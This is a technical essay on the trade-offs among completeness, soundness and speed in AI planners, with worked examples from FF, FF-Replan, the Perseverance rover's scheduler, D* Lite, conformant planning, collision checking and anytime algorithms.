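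After vacuuming, the robot has one unit of battery left. In the relaxed problem it can use that unit for both moves, so the estimate falls to two and FF commits to vacuuming. In the real problem the robot can now get no further than B. FF searches for a state with an estimate below two, runs out of states and fails, although sweeping would have left enough battery for both moves. Katz and colleagues describe the relaxation as obviously weak for resources that the robot can't replenish, because it ignores their consumption.

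Without the pruning, enforced hill-climbing can fail only because of dead ends. When step 2 runs out of states, it has examined every state that the robot could still reach. None of them was a goal state, because a goal state has an estimate of zero and would have ended the search. A planner could therefore use the method safely on any problem without dead ends, if it could recognize such problems. Hoffmann and Nebel prove that recognizing them is PSPACE-complete in general, so it is as hard as planning itself. Quick tests can recognize some of them, but FF doesn't use these tests, partly because enforced hill-climbing often succeeds on problems with dead ends.

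Instead, FF tries enforced hill-climbing and, if that fails, throws away all its work and starts again with a complete search. This search always examines the state with the lowest estimate next and prunes no actions. In the cleaning problem it also tries vacuuming first, but it keeps the brush option on its list and comes back to it.

Hoffmann and Nebel report that when enforced hill-climbing fails, it usually fails very quickly, so little time is wasted. They also tried repeating it with random choices, but this did not help, apparently because the problems it had failed on had too many dead ends for random choices to avoid.

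The second search makes FF complete, but it may take exponential time.

### When pruning removes the useful action

Helpful-action pruning can remove every solution even from a problem without dead ends. Hoffmann and Nebel give an abstract example that can be illustrated with two lamps. Lamp A is off, lamp B is on, and the goal is to have both on. One switch turns A on and B off, and another turns B on and A off. The robot could also connect a cable and then turn A on without affecting B.

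In the relaxed problem, pressing the first switch is enough, because B stays on. That plan doesn't include connecting the cable, so the pruned search never tries it. The search can only switch back and forth between the lamps, and it fails once it has visited both states.

In tests of FF, enforced hill-climbing failed on exactly the same problems with and without the pruning. But its designers had many of these problems in mind when they developed FF, and they acknowledge that this biased the program towards them.

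Planners of this kind did worse on a later set of problems. Baier and Botea (2009), in *Improving Planning Performance Using Low-Conflict Relaxed Plans*, describe a hoist outside a depot that is holding one crate, with a second crate still in a container. From outside, the hoist can reach only the storage area by the entrance. The solution is to drive in and put the first crate further back. In the relaxation, both crates fit into the area by the entrance, because dropping the first doesn't make the area occupied. The relaxed plan therefore never includes driving in, which is the only useful action then.

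At a planning competition in 2006, only one entrant solved the last twelve of the 30 storage problems. These were not much larger than the others, and finding some plan for them takes only polynomial time. Baier and Botea blame heuristics that oversimplify the problem. Their planner looks for relaxed plans with fewer conflicts, such as two crates in one place, and it solved more problems overall than leading planners of the time.

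Falling back on a complete search would have kept such planners from wrongly reporting that no plan exists, but it would not have made them fast. Pruning saves time when the omitted actions are useless. When they aren't, the planner ends up doing the long search the designer wanted to avoid.

### Adding actions back when the search gets stuck

FF goes from a heavily pruned search to an unpruned one in a single step. Under-approximation refinement is more gradual, because the planner starts with a small subset of the actions and adds more whenever its search gets stuck.

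The parcel problem has eleven actions if we count each move, and each pick-up and put-down in each room, separately. A planner could begin with only the four in the relaxed plan. With those, the robot can deliver the parcel but can then do nothing more in C. The new relaxed plan from there is to charge, move to B and move to A. Once the planner adds these three actions, it finds the correct plan without having to consider putting the parcel down in B or picking it up again in C.

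Every plan found this way is correct, because the planner leaves actions out but doesn't change what the remaining ones require or do. If the search fails, however, a plan may still exist unless the planner has already added all eleven actions. With the delete relaxation, by contrast, a failed search proves that no plan exists, but a plan it finds may not work in the original problem.

To stay complete, the planner has to add at least one action each time it gets stuck and try the new actions in the states it has already examined as well as in new ones. With finitely many actions and states, it then either finds a plan or proves that there is none. In the worst case, it does as much work as a full search, plus the work of returning to earlier states.

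### The scheduler on the Perseverance rover

Since October 2023, NASA has operated its Perseverance rover on Mars with a planner that gives up completeness and has no complete search to fall back on. Strictly speaking, it is a scheduler. Engineers on Earth send a list of activities, and the program decides when the rover carries them out, sleeps to recharge, and heats its motors and instruments.

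The engineers give the rover instructions for one or more Martian days at a time and can't predict exactly how long each activity will take. On earlier missions, they fixed the start times in advance and left generous margins. *Onboard Planning for the Mars 2020 Perseverance Rover* (Gaines, Chien and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of several campaigns by the older Curiosity rover, in which command sequences finished more than 20% early on average. Curiosity then waited, awake and using energy, for the next start time. An onboard scheduler can use that time or let the rover sleep.

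*Prototyping an Onboard Scheduler for the Mars 2020 Rover* (Rabideau and Benowitz, 2017) describes a scheduler that considers activities in order of priority. For each one, it finds the start times that respect all limits, including those on battery charge, power and data, given the activities already in the schedule. It chooses the earliest, or leaves the activity out if there are none. It never moves or removes a scheduled activity during that run.

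The Mars 2020 team chose a scheduler that never goes back on its choices because the rover's computer is slow. Its processor runs at 133 MHz, and the scheduler gets only a fraction of its time. The scheduler's worst-case running time grows with the cube of the number of activities, which is manageable. A scheduler that went back on its choices might have to try a vast number of combinations, since even 40 activities have about 8 × 10⁴⁷ possible orders. The mission also kept its requirements loose enough to permit the simpler method, and did not require the best schedule or even one that includes every mandatory activity. Gaines (2025) says in *The Mars 2020 OnBoard Planner* that never going back makes the planner less complete but significantly reduces computation.

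A scheduler that gives up completeness can miss a schedule that exists. For example, suppose the rover has a four-hour window for two tasks that take two hours each and can't overlap. One task is flexible and the other must start at hour 0. If the flexible task has the higher priority, the scheduler places it at the earliest possible time, hour 0, and then can't fit the other. Both would fit if the flexible task started at hour 2. Rabideau and Benowitz describe the same pitfall.

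The engineers can prevent this by giving the fixed task the higher priority. In effect, they do part of the search on Earth, where computers are faster. Chi, Chien and Agrawal automated this step in *Using Squeaky Wheel Optimization to Derive Problem Specific Control Information* (2018). Their program simulates the rover's day many times with varying durations, records which activities the scheduler left out, raises their priority and reruns the simulations. If it raises priorities by a fixed amount, it can enter a cycle in which two activities alternately displace each other. Moving the omitted activities straight to the top avoids many of these cycles, but not all. They report better results than with several fixed rules, including priorities taken from a human expert's schedule. In 2022, Gaines and colleagues still described this approach as a prototype, and the mission had not decided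 which tools to use.

Under the rules of the 2017 prototype, sometimes no order of priorities lets the scheduler place every mandatory activity, although Chi and colleagues assume that one does. Suppose a flexible task takes one hour, and a second task has to start when it ends but may only start at hour 3. The scheduler has to place the flexible task first, because the second depends on it. It puts the flexible task at hour 0, so the second would have to start at hour 1, which isn't allowed. Both would fit if the flexible task started at hour 2, but no order of priorities produces that schedule. The engineers would have to restrict the flexible task's start time themselves.

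The scheduler also considers at most a fixed number of activities in one run. Others wait in what the team calls a hopper until there is room. Each run starts from scratch with the rover's current state, so the scheduler can still add an activity it left out earlier, unless the activity's start time has passed.

In its first year of regular use, the scheduler completed more than 6,500 runs, averaging six seconds each. Gaines credits it with nearly 800 metres of extra driving and better use of energy. The team recorded five anomalies that involved flaws in the scheduler's software. Two anomalies each caused the mission to lose an activity. In one of these cases, the scheduler had failed to place the activity, although the software was not the only cause.

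*Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025) reports that by 25 September 2025 the scheduler had completed 10,688 runs and carried out 384 plans covering 656 Martian days. By then it was the standard way of operating the rover, and no anomaly had forced the team to return to fixed start times. In an informal analysis of more than 300 of those days, the rover completed 96% of its optional activities, which the engineers include in case there is time and energy to spare.

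All of these results compare the scheduler with fixed timetables or with the engineers' own requests. Nobody seems to have measured how many more activities a complete scheduler would have fitted in. The number is probably small, because the engineers choose activities that should fit and set the priorities to suit the scheduler. Missing an observation also matters less than missing a chance to brake. The rover's record is much weaker evidence about planners that have to find the only way out of a dangerous situation.

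### Motion planners that sample at random

A planner that moves a robot arm between obstacles has to deal with infinitely many positions, so it can't examine them all. Many motion planners therefore choose positions at random. One common type discards the positions in which the robot would hit something and links nearby pairs if the robot can move straight from one to the other. It then looks for a route through the resulting network. (Planners often check each link only at spaced points, which can let a collision through.)

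A sampling-based planner can't be complete in the ordinary sense, because an unlucky series of samples may miss every route. It can be probabilistically complete, meaning that if a path exists, its probability of finding one approaches 1 as the number of samples grows. This guarantee normally requires a path with some clearance on all sides. If a doorway is exactly as wide as the robot, the chance that a random position lines up with it is zero.

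The proof for the network method starts with a path that has some clearance and covers it with *k* small regions, chosen so that the robot can move straight from any point in one region to any point in the next. Once every region contains a sample, the network contains a path. If a single sample lands in each region with probability at least *p*, the chance that *n* samples all miss a particular region is at most (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that they miss at least one of the regions is therefore at most *k*(1 − *p*)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows.

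With ten regions and a *p* of one in a thousand, 10,000 samples leave a chance of failure below one in 2,000. But *p* depends on how tight the path is. If the path passes through a gap that one sample in 100,000 hits on average, there is a 90% chance that all 10,000 samples miss it.

A planner that samples positions usually can't report that no path exists. If 10,000 samples haven't produced a path, the gap may be blocked or open but narrow, and the samples look the same in both cases. More samples make a wide gap less likely but never rule out a narrow one. In the parcel problem, a planner can prove that a goal is impossible because it eventually runs out of states to check, but a planner that samples from infinitely many positions never runs out.

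Knowledge about the building can make a failure more informative. If the architect guarantees that every doorway is wide enough for *p* to be at least one in a thousand, and that no route needs more than ten regions, then failure after 10,000 samples is strong evidence, though not proof, that the way is blocked. A proof would take a different method.

A planner can also divide the space into a grid and search every cell. The search always ends and can correctly report that no path exists on that grid. But if the cells are 20 centimetres wide, the grid may contain no path through a gap that leaves the robot five centimetres to spare. A finer grid would contain the path, but halving the cell width multiplies the number of cells by eight in three dimensions, and by 64 for an arm with six joints.

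## How do planners come to return plans that are wrong?

FF uses the plan for its easier problem only to guide the search, but a planner that returns such a plan as its answer is unsound. Designers sometimes choose this because the easier problem may be the only one a program can solve in time.

A planner can return a wrong plan in at least four ways. It may treat chance events as choices it can make, assume that unseen space is free of obstacles, plan for only some of the possible starting states, or check a path for collisions only at intervals.

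### Treating chance as a choice

A robot that drives down an icy ramp may reach the bottom or tip over. To guarantee that the robot reaches its goal, a planner has to find a response to every possible outcome of every action. *Fault tolerant planning* notes that deciding whether such a plan exists is EXPTIME-complete, so every general method takes exponential time in the worst case. If each action has only one possible outcome, the problem is only PSPACE-complete.

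Yoon, Fern and Givan (2007), in *FF-Replan*, describe a planner that solves only the problem without chance:

1. Before the robot starts, replace every action that has several possible outcomes with actions that have one outcome each.
2. Run FF on the result.
3. Carry out the plan one action at a time, and compare each new state with the predicted one.
4. If they differ, go back to step 2 from the current state.

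Step 1 has two versions. The single-outcome version keeps only one outcome per action, usually the most likely. The all-outcomes version turns each outcome into a separate action, so "drive down the ramp" becomes "drive down and arrive" and "drive down and tip over". FF can then use whichever of the two helps it reach the goal, as if the robot could choose not to tip over.

Suppose there are five icy ramps between the robot and its goal. Driving down a ramp takes one action and succeeds with probability 0.9. Otherwise the robot tips over and can't get up, which is a dead end. Going around a ramp takes two actions and always works.

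In both versions the ramps look perfectly safe and shorten the plan. FF is biased towards short plans, so it returns the one that uses the five ramps instead of the ten actions that go around them. The robot then reaches the goal with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59%, although a plan exists that always succeeds. Replanning doesn't help, because the first unexpected state is the robot lying on its side, and no plan works from there.

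The same plan would be a good one if a robot that failed slid back to the top of the ramp instead of ending up in a dead end, even with the same probabilities. The robot would try again until it succeeded, and the five ramps would take 5.6 actions on average instead of ten.

Yoon and colleagues point out that the all-outcomes version guarantees that any action it chooses begins some plan with a chance of reaching the goal. The planner is therefore unsound only if someone reads its output as a claim that the plan will reach the goal, rather than that it may.

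### Where FF-Replan won and where it failed

The single-outcome version of FF-Replan won the first international competition for probabilistic planners in 2004, although most of its rivals reasoned about the probabilities explicitly. Each planner had 15 minutes for 30 attempts at a problem. In the problems about stacking blocks and delivering boxes, a failed action might drop a block on the table or take a truck to the wrong city, but it never led to a dead end. FF-Replan reached the goal in all 30 attempts at 12 of these 14 problems.

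FF-Replan did much worse on problems with dead ends. In one problem, a car could take a road with spare tyres along the way or a road without any. FF-Replan succeeded in 7 of 30 attempts, while another planner succeeded in all 30. In a version of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle where moving two disks at once is faster but riskier, FF-Replan failed every time, and the best of the other planners succeeded 17 times.

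The single-outcome version can also miss plans. One of the 2004 problems had actions that rarely succeeded, so the robot had to repeat them until they did. The most likely outcome of such an action is that nothing happens. FF-Replan kept only that outcome, which gave FF an unsolvable problem, and FF-Replan failed all 30 attempts. When Yoon and colleagues later tried the all-outcomes version on the same problem, it succeeded 30 times.

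They also ran the all-outcomes version on the 2006 competition problems, though it had not entered that competition. It succeeded more often than the official winner in eight of the nine domains, including four of the five that had dead ends. But they warn that most of the competition problems did not test how well a planner handles chance. For example, many of the 2006 driving problems with flat tyres needed no careful choice of route, and FF-Replan seems to have been lucky in others.

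Little and Thiebaux (2007), in *Probabilistic planning vs replanning*, described the problems that do test it and called them "probabilistically interesting". The blog post *Probabilistically interesting planning problems (2018)* summarizes their three conditions. There must be more than one route to the goal, the choice of action must affect which route is likely, and there must be a dead end that the planner can avoid without giving up on the goal. The last condition means that at some point two actions could both still lead to the goal, but one is more likely to end in the dead end. The icy ramps meet all three conditions.

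Their simplest example is a person stuck on a roof after the ladder has fallen. Climbing down alone is quick but ends in a broken neck 40% of the time. Calling for help takes longer but always works. The single-outcome version keeps only the more likely result of climbing, success, so the planner chooses to climb. The planner also chooses to climb in the all-outcomes version, because that plan is shorter.

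A third version handles this example correctly. It also creates one action per outcome, but it gives the action for an outcome with probability *p* a cost of −log *p*, so the plan with the lowest total cost is the one whose exact sequence of outcomes is most likely. With natural logarithms, each drive down a ramp has a cost of 0.105 and each way around has a cost of 0, so the planner chooses to go around.

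A planner that looks for the single most likely sequence of outcomes can choose the wrong action when several outcomes of a better action all lead to the goal. Suppose a door leads to the goal 60% of the time and otherwise locks the robot in. A lift stops at the first or second floor with equal probability, and the robot can always reach the goal from either. The planner chooses the door even though the lift is certain to work, because each of the two sequences with the lift has a probability of only 50%.

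*Dijkstra as an Oracle for Online Stochastic Shortest Path Navigation (2026)* argues that removing chance does not in itself lose the information a planner needs, and that plans go wrong because of the costs planners then assign to actions. In the lift example, however, the right costs would have to reflect what happens after both outcomes, which is much of what the planner was trying to avoid working out.

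### Preparing for bad outcomes

Sampling is one way to bring some of the chance back. Yoon and colleagues suggest hindsight optimization, in which the program randomly picks an outcome for every chance event, plans for that future, and repeats this many times. The robot then takes the first action that most of the plans have in common. On the ramps this makes the same mistake as before. The first ramp is safe in 90% of the imagined futures, and the planner is given that outcome in advance, so about 90% of the plans begin by driving down it. A later paper, *Probabilistic Planning via Determinization in Hindsight* (Yoon, Fern and colleagues, 2008), reports that a planner based on hindsight optimization beat FF-Replan on many problems, and also gives examples where the approach goes wrong.

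Another of their suggestions, policy rollout, works better on the ramps. The program simulates each possible first action many times, with FF-Replan choosing all the later ones, and compares the results. If the robot goes around the first ramp and then takes the other four, it succeeds 66% of the time, compared with 59% if it takes all five. So the robot goes around. The same comparison at each later ramp sends it around those too, and it reaches the goal safely. With only 100 simulations per action, though, random variation is about as large as the difference between 59% and 66%, so the program would often choose wrongly. A prototype clearly improved on FF-Replan in a 2006 domain where blocks can explode.

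Neither method guarantees a correct plan. A planner can guarantee one by searching for a strong policy, which prescribes an action for every state that may arise and reaches the goal whatever happens. *FONDANT (2026)* presents a sound and complete planner that finds such policies. For each state, it returns a strong policy, a policy that may reach the goal but isn't guaranteed to, or a certificate that the goal is unreachable. In the ramp example, such a planner would route around the ramps. If the ways around were closed, it could still return a plan that uses the ramps, but it would mark that plan as one that may fail.

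Many problems have no strong policy, because in the physical world almost any action can fail. *Fault tolerant planning* studies plans that work as long as no more than a fixed number of actions fail. In its example, a robot drives along roads where it may get a flat tyre, and can pick up one spare at each of two places. With a plan for no faults, the robot drives straight to the goal. With a plan for one fault, it picks up the spare on the way, and with a plan for two, it first makes a detour to fetch the other spare.

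If every action has one intended outcome and the number of faults is fixed, planning of this kind is still PSPACE-complete, so in the worst case it is no harder than planning that ignores faults. In the ramps example, allowing for even one fault would make the planner choose the way around. The user has to decide how many faults to allow for, and the plan is no longer guaranteed to work if more occur.

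### Assuming that unseen space is free

Robots still use FF-Replan's approach, as *POrTAL (2025)* shows with a robot that has to find a cup. The cup is probably on the desk but may be on the kitchen table, which is on the way. A planner that considers only the most likely place sends the robot past the table without looking. If the cup isn't on the desk, the robot has to go back, and the only harm is lost time.

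A robot that navigates through an unfamiliar building takes a similar risk when it assumes every place it hasn't seen is free. One well-known method for this kind of navigation is D* Lite, which Sven Koenig and Maxim Likhachev published in 2002. It divides the floor into cells, treats unseen cells as open, and stores each cell's distance to the goal. The robot always moves to the neighbouring cell that gives the shortest route. When its sensors find a blocked cell, the program recalculates the distances of the cells next to it. If any of those change, it recalculates their neighbours' distances too, and stops when further changes can't affect the robot's best route.

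The program measures distance from each cell to the goal, which stays in place while the robot moves. An obstacle near the robot therefore does not change the distances from cells beyond it, and the program can often repair the route by updating a small part of the map.

The assumption itself saves even more time, because the planner has to plan for only one map. If 30 cells are unseen and each may be free or blocked, there are more than a billion possible maps. To find the best route on average, a planner would have to consider what the robot might discover at each step and how it should respond.

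The plan is wrong when it treats a blocked route as open. Replanning repairs this error if the robot can always turn back and the obstacles don't move. Each failed route reveals at least one blocked cell that the map showed as open, and the number of cells is finite, so the robot can fail only a finite number of times. It eventually either reaches the goal or has a map that contains no route. In the second case, the building contains no route either, because the map never shows an open cell as blocked. The robot therefore reaches every goal that it can reach, even though many of its plans may be wrong.

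But the robot may take a long way. Suppose the goal is 22 metres away along an unseen corridor, or 25 metres away along a route it knows is open. It takes the corridor and finds a locked door after 20 metres. After driving back and taking the other route, it has covered 65 metres instead of 25.

If the battery lasts only 60 metres, the robot stops five metres short of its goal. The new plan after the locked door was correct, but it came too late. Replanning also comes too late when the robot drives down a step that it can't climb back up and then finds the way blocked.

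Replanning can also come too late if the robot is moving fast. A robot that drives at 2 metres per second, takes half a second to react and brakes at 1 metre per second squared needs 3 metres to stop: 1 metre while it reacts and 2 metres while it brakes. A faster planner could shorten only the reaction time. If the robot comes around a corner and sees an obstacle 2 metres ahead, it hits it at about 1.4 metres per second.

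Treating unseen space as blocked would restore soundness, but a robot in an unfamiliar building would then never leave the area it can see from its starting point, so it would miss most of the routes that exist. A better solution is to assume that unseen space is clear when choosing a route, but not when deciding what the robot may do next. The robot heads for the corridor but drives slowly enough to stop within the space it can see. With 2 metres of clear view, it would have to slow down to about 1.5 metres per second. It would enter the corridor only if it had enough charge to drive 20 metres in, come back and take the known route.

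With these rules, the robot's route may still be wrong, but each movement it makes is safe as long as the obstacles stand still and its sensors work. If people or other vehicles can come around a corner, the designer must also assume a maximum speed for them.

### Planning for some of the starting states

Sometimes a robot can't observe anything while it carries out its plan, so it can't detect that the plan is wrong. Planning under these conditions is called conformant planning, and it requires one fixed sequence of actions that works from every possible starting state. In *Improvements to the Generate-and-Complete Approach to Conformant Planning*, Fang, Zhan and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to reach the centre of a five-by-five grid without knowing which cell it starts in. Moving against a wall has no effect.

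The robot can solve this by moving left four times and up four times, which takes it to the upper left corner wherever it started. From there it moves right twice and down twice. But conformant planning is EXPSPACE-complete in general, which makes it even harder than planning with chance events that the robot can observe.

A planner could turn the problem into an ordinary one by keeping a separate copy of the world for each possible starting state. It would then look for a sequence of actions that works in all the copies. The grid has ten facts, one for each column and one for each row, so 25 copies take 250 facts. A grid of 100 by 100 cells has 200 facts and 10,000 starting states, so the copies take two million facts.

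Alban Grastien and Enrico Scala's planner CPCES makes copies for only a few of the starting states. As Fang and colleagues describe it, the planner works in a loop:

1. Choose a small set of possible starting states.
2. Use an ordinary planner to find a plan that works from all the states in the set. If there is none, report that the whole problem has no solution.
3. Look for a possible starting state from which this plan fails.
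4. If there is none, return the plan. Otherwise, add the state to the set and go back to step 2.

Suppose the set starts with only the upper left corner. The ordinary planner returns "right, right, down, down", which is wrong for the other 24 cells. The check in step 3 might find that this plan fails from the lower right corner, and the planner then adds that cell to the set. A plan for both corners has to bring the two copies of the robot together by pushing them against walls, for example with the 12 actions above.

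This plan works from all 25 cells. Every action either moves two copies of the robot by the same amount or stops one of them at a wall, so the copies never change places. A robot that starts between the two corners therefore stays between the copies that started in those corners. Both copies end up in the centre, so the robot does too. The planner needed 20 facts instead of 250. Two corners are also enough on the 100 by 100 grid, where the planner needs 400 facts instead of two million.

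Fang and colleagues call the translation in step 2 complete but unsound. It is complete because a plan that works from every starting state also works from the few in the set, so if no plan exists for those few, the planner can safely report that none works from every state. It is unsound because a plan for the few may fail from the other starting states.

The loop as a whole is sound because it returns a plan only when step 3 finds no failure. It also stops if the ordinary planner and the check do, because there are only finitely many starting states to add and each addition is new. The last plan failed from the added state, so that state wasn't already in the set.

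Step 3 has to cover every starting state, because simulating a few cases can easily miss a failure. If a plan fails from one of 10,000 starting states, 100 random tests have a 1% chance of finding it. A check like the one CPCES uses instead expresses the starting conditions, the plan and the statement "the plan fails" as one logical formula, and a program searches for a way to make the formula true. Any solution describes a starting state from which the plan fails, and if there is no solution, the plan is correct. The search can take exponential time in the worst case, but it doesn't have to list all the starting states.

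An older planner, T0, first tries a small translation that is sound but incomplete, so any plan it finds is correct. If it finds none, it moves to a complete translation, which may be exponentially larger. Both planners give correct plans in the end, but if someone stops them early, T0 has either a correct plan or none, while CPCES may have a plan that fails from most starting states.

Fang and colleagues built a similar loop into another planner, which first finds a plan for one starting state and then inserts actions to make it work from the others. Their improved version solved 989 of 1,179 test problems, while the best existing planner solved 784. The older version sometimes returned correct but very long plans, including one with 4,269 actions when 268 were enough.

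### Checking a path every five centimetres

Motion planners test thousands of short movements for collisions, and these tests often take most of their running time. To save time, many planners test a movement only at certain points along the way. They accept the whole movement as free of collisions if all these points are, even though a collision could occur between them.

Suppose a robot arm moves a thin probe sideways across a workbench, and the planner checks its position every 5 centimetres. A post 3 centimetres wide stands in the way at a random position. The planner notices the post only if one of the checks falls inside it, which happens with probability 3/5. It misses the post 40% of the time. In general, with checks a distance *s* apart, it misses an obstacle of width *w* with probability 1 − *w*/*s* if *w* is smaller than *s*, and never otherwise. (For a wide robot that drives straight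 at the post, *w* includes the length of the robot, so the danger lies mainly in thin moving parts and clipped corners.)

The risk for a whole plan can be much higher than 40%. A planner that looks for short paths tries many movements and keeps those that pass the test. If ten shortcuts each lead through such a post, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.6¹⁰, or more than 99%. The planner is then likely to include the wrong shortcut in the plan because it is shorter than the way around.

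The designer can restore soundness by enlarging every obstacle in the model by 2.5 centimetres on each side. Every point on the path lies within 2.5 centimetres of a point that the planner checks. So if the probe would touch an obstacle, the nearest checked point lies inside the enlarged obstacle or on its edge, and the planner rejects the movement, even if the obstacle is as thin as a sheet of paper.

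The 5 centimetres must be the furthest that any part of the robot moves between two checks. If an arm one metre long turns by three degrees, its tip moves 5.2 centimetres, so even a small turn at the shoulder can be too large. If engineers need another 2 centimetres for errors in the robot's sensors, they have to add the two margins.

Enlarging obstacles by a margin makes the planner incomplete. A thin probe fits through a 4-centimetre gap between two posts, but the enlarged posts overlap and close the gap in the model. Similarly, the planner can no longer find a path for a 60-centimetre-wide robot through a 64-centimetre door. If that door is the only way out, the planner finds no path, although one exists.

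More checks reduce the loss. With checks every centimetre, the margin shrinks to half a centimetre and the planner can use gaps more than a centimetre wider than the robot, but it needs five times as many checks. To pass through a gap that leaves *c* on each side, the planner needs checks less than 2*c* apart. On a ten-metre path, that means about 250 checks for 2 centimetres of room on each side and 5,000 for one millimetre.

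Continuous collision checking avoids this choice by testing the whole movement. One method computes the distance from the robot to the nearest obstacle. If that distance is 40 centimetres, the robot can't hit anything until some part of it has moved 40 centimetres, so the program skips ahead to that point and computes the distance again.

For example, suppose the probe moves one metre in a straight line past a thin wire that is 40 centimetres along the path and 3 centimetres to the side. The program can skip 40 centimetres, then 3, 4, 8 and 16, and a final skip of 31 takes it past the end. These six distance computations prove that the movement is safe. Checking every 5 centimetres would take 21 tests and, without the margin, would prove nothing about thin obstacles.

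Computing a distance takes longer than testing one position for collision, so six distance computations may not be faster than 21 tests. The skips also become very short in tight places, and if the robot would touch an obstacle, they shrink towards zero without end. The program therefore has to stop at some smallest distance, say a tenth of a millimetre, and report a collision. It then rejects paths through a few extremely narrow gaps but remains sound.

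Recent motion planners have instead made the checks at intervals much faster. Some use special processor instructions to test several positions at once, and others test thousands in parallel on a graphics card. A program that can test eight positions in the time one used to take can space its checks 0.625 centimetres apart instead of 5. It then cannot miss the 3-centimetre post, and the margin it needs falls to about 0.3 centimetres. It still needs that margin, because without one it would miss a wire one millimetre thick 84% of the time.

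### Which errors can a designer describe in advance?

In *DPOCL*, Young and Moore found that most existing programs for planning what to say in an explanation were neither sound nor complete. They accept that an efficient planner may have to give up these properties, but say its designers should then determine under what conditions it puts flaws into a plan and what kind of flaws these are. Otherwise, they argue, nobody can fully judge whether the planner is useful for a particular task.

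Checking for collisions at intervals meets this standard best. The planner can miss a collision only if the robot would overlap an obstacle for less than the distance between two checks. Before the robot makes any plans, engineers can measure the thinnest object in a workshop and choose the interval accordingly.

Planning for only some of the starting states also meets this condition, because the plan is correct from every state in the chosen set and anyone can read the list of those states. Without the check in step 3, a designer wouldn't know which other starting states the plan fails from, but would know to look for failures only among them.

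With the free-space assumption, a route can be wrong only where it crosses cells that the robot hasn't seen, and the planner can mark those cells on the map. The harm from an error depends on whether the robot can stop and return in time. Engineers can calculate this from the robot's speed, brakes, battery and sensor range, but only if they also know which movements it can't undo.

FF-Replan is the hardest case. Little and Thiébaux described the conditions under which it is likely to fail, and the decisive one is an avoidable dead end. But recognizing whether a problem has dead ends is as hard as planning itself, as Hoffmann and Nebel proved for problems without chance. For a small set of actions, an engineer may be able to go through the ways in which each can fail and see that none is permanent. For a large domain model, the conditions are known but nobody may be able to tell whether they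 hold, and the planner gives no warning when they do. (Learned planners often lack even a description of the conditions.)

If engineers know which parts of a domain model are doubtful, they can tell the user how probable it is that a plan will work. *Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models* (Nguyen, Kambhampati and Do, 2011) describes a method in which the person who writes the model marks requirements and effects that may not be real, and gives a probability for each. For example, a gripper may have a defect that stops it from lifting heavy balls. Each combination of these possibilities is one complete model, and a plan's robustness is the total probability of the models in which it works.

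In one example, there are three doubtful points, so there are eight possible models. The plan works in six of them, so its robustness is 0.75 if all eight are equally likely. If the modeller thinks one of the doubtful requirements is 90% likely to be real, the robustness falls to 0.55.

They distinguish such doubts from chance. A robot that slides back down an icy ramp may succeed at the next attempt, but a gripper with the defect will fail with the heavy ball every time. A planner that treats the defect as chance would therefore wrongly predict that repeated attempts can help.

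Each doubtful point doubles the number of models, so 30 points give more than a billion, and computing the robustness becomes a hard problem itself. And if nobody listed the gripper as doubtful, the plan to lift the heavy ball has a robustness of 1, even if the gripper can't lift it.

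## What should a planner do when time runs out?

A polynomial-time planner can still miss a deadline, and an exponential-time planner can meet one if the problem is small. On a computer that carries out ten million steps per second, a planner that needs 2ⁿ steps for a problem with *n* facts takes 0.1 seconds when there are 20 facts, while a planner that needs *n*⁶ steps takes 6.4 seconds. With 30 facts, the exponential planner takes 107 seconds and the polynomial one takes 73. If a vehicle needs a plan within half a second, only the exponential planner is fast enough for the smaller problem, and neither is fast enough for the larger one.

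Dean and Boddy (1988), in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*, argue that polynomial time is not enough for many planning tasks, because a right answer that comes too late is no more useful than no answer. They write that a robot needs the best answer it can get in the time it has.

### A plan for a place the vehicle has left

A vehicle travelling at 15 metres per second covers 6 metres during 0.4 seconds of planning. If it can brake at 6 metres per second squared, it needs 18.75 metres to stop. So if an obstacle is 20 metres ahead when the planner reads the sensors, "brake now" is a correct plan. By the time the planner returns it, only 14 metres are left, and the vehicle hits the obstacle at about 7.5 metres per second.

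The planner was sound, since its plan works from the starting state it was given. The vehicle was no longer in that state.

Designers can avoid this by starting the plan from the state the vehicle will be in 0.4 seconds later. The planner can then detect that braking will not be enough and search for a way to steer around the obstacle. But this only helps if the planner is guaranteed to finish within 0.4 seconds, so its worst-case running time matters more than its average.

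### Answers that improve with time

Dean and Boddy's example is a robot that sorts objects on a conveyor belt. A partition hides part of the belt, so the robot sees each object only shortly before it reaches the end. The longer the robot analyses an image, the more likely it is to classify the object correctly. Objects arrive irregularly, and the belt may speed up. A program that always takes three seconds finishes too late when the robot has only two, and it can't use the extra time to improve its answer when the robot has ten.

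A planner that may run out of time can use an anytime algorithm, which can pause and resume with almost no overhead, has an answer whenever it is stopped, and improves its answers predictably as it runs. A curve called a performance profile shows how the value of the answer grows with computing time.

A robot can use these curves to decide how to divide its computing time. Suppose object A reaches the end of the belt in two seconds and object B in four, and the robot has one processor. Dean and Boddy's method works backwards from the last deadline. Only B is left during the final two seconds, so B gets all of that time. The method then divides the first two seconds into small slices and gives each slice to the object whose answer would improve more. If both objects have the same curve and each further second helps less than the one before, A gets all of the first two seconds, because B already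 has two. If B is much harder to recognize, it gets some of the first two seconds as well. When a new object appears, the robot recalculates the division.

They also give a rule for when to stop planning if only the total time matters. The robot should act as soon as another second of planning would save less than a second of action. For example, if a planner that runs for *t* seconds finds a route that takes 60 + 36/*t* seconds to drive, it should stop after six seconds, for a total of 72. Stopping after three or twelve seconds gives a total of 75. When a delay does harm beyond the lost time, the robot has to compare utilities instead, as Doyle and Patil recommended for reasoning in general.

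The calculation is simple because the example supplies the curve. In practice, engineers have to estimate it from earlier runs, and the next problem may be harder than the ones in those runs. Dean and Boddy also assume that the robot's responses don't affect one another, and they warn that the problem can become arbitrarily complex once actions take significant time.

The anytime approach suits planning less well than classification. A robot can guess an object's class after a tenth of a second and be right more often than not, but the first half of a plan may not lead to the goal. An anytime planner usually looks for any complete plan first, then spends its remaining time improving it. It has nothing to return until it finds that first plan, and finding one can take exponential time on a hard problem.

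### Starting to move before the search ends

A robot can also gain time by planning while it moves. For example, a robot may have to reach a gate that closes in 20 seconds. It has to drive down a corridor for eight seconds and then turn left or right, and either branch takes six more seconds. Its planner needs ten seconds to work out which branch leads to the gate. If the robot waits for the answer before moving, it arrives after 24 seconds, which is too late. If it sets off at once, it reaches the fork after eight seconds, waits there for two, and gets to the gate after 16.

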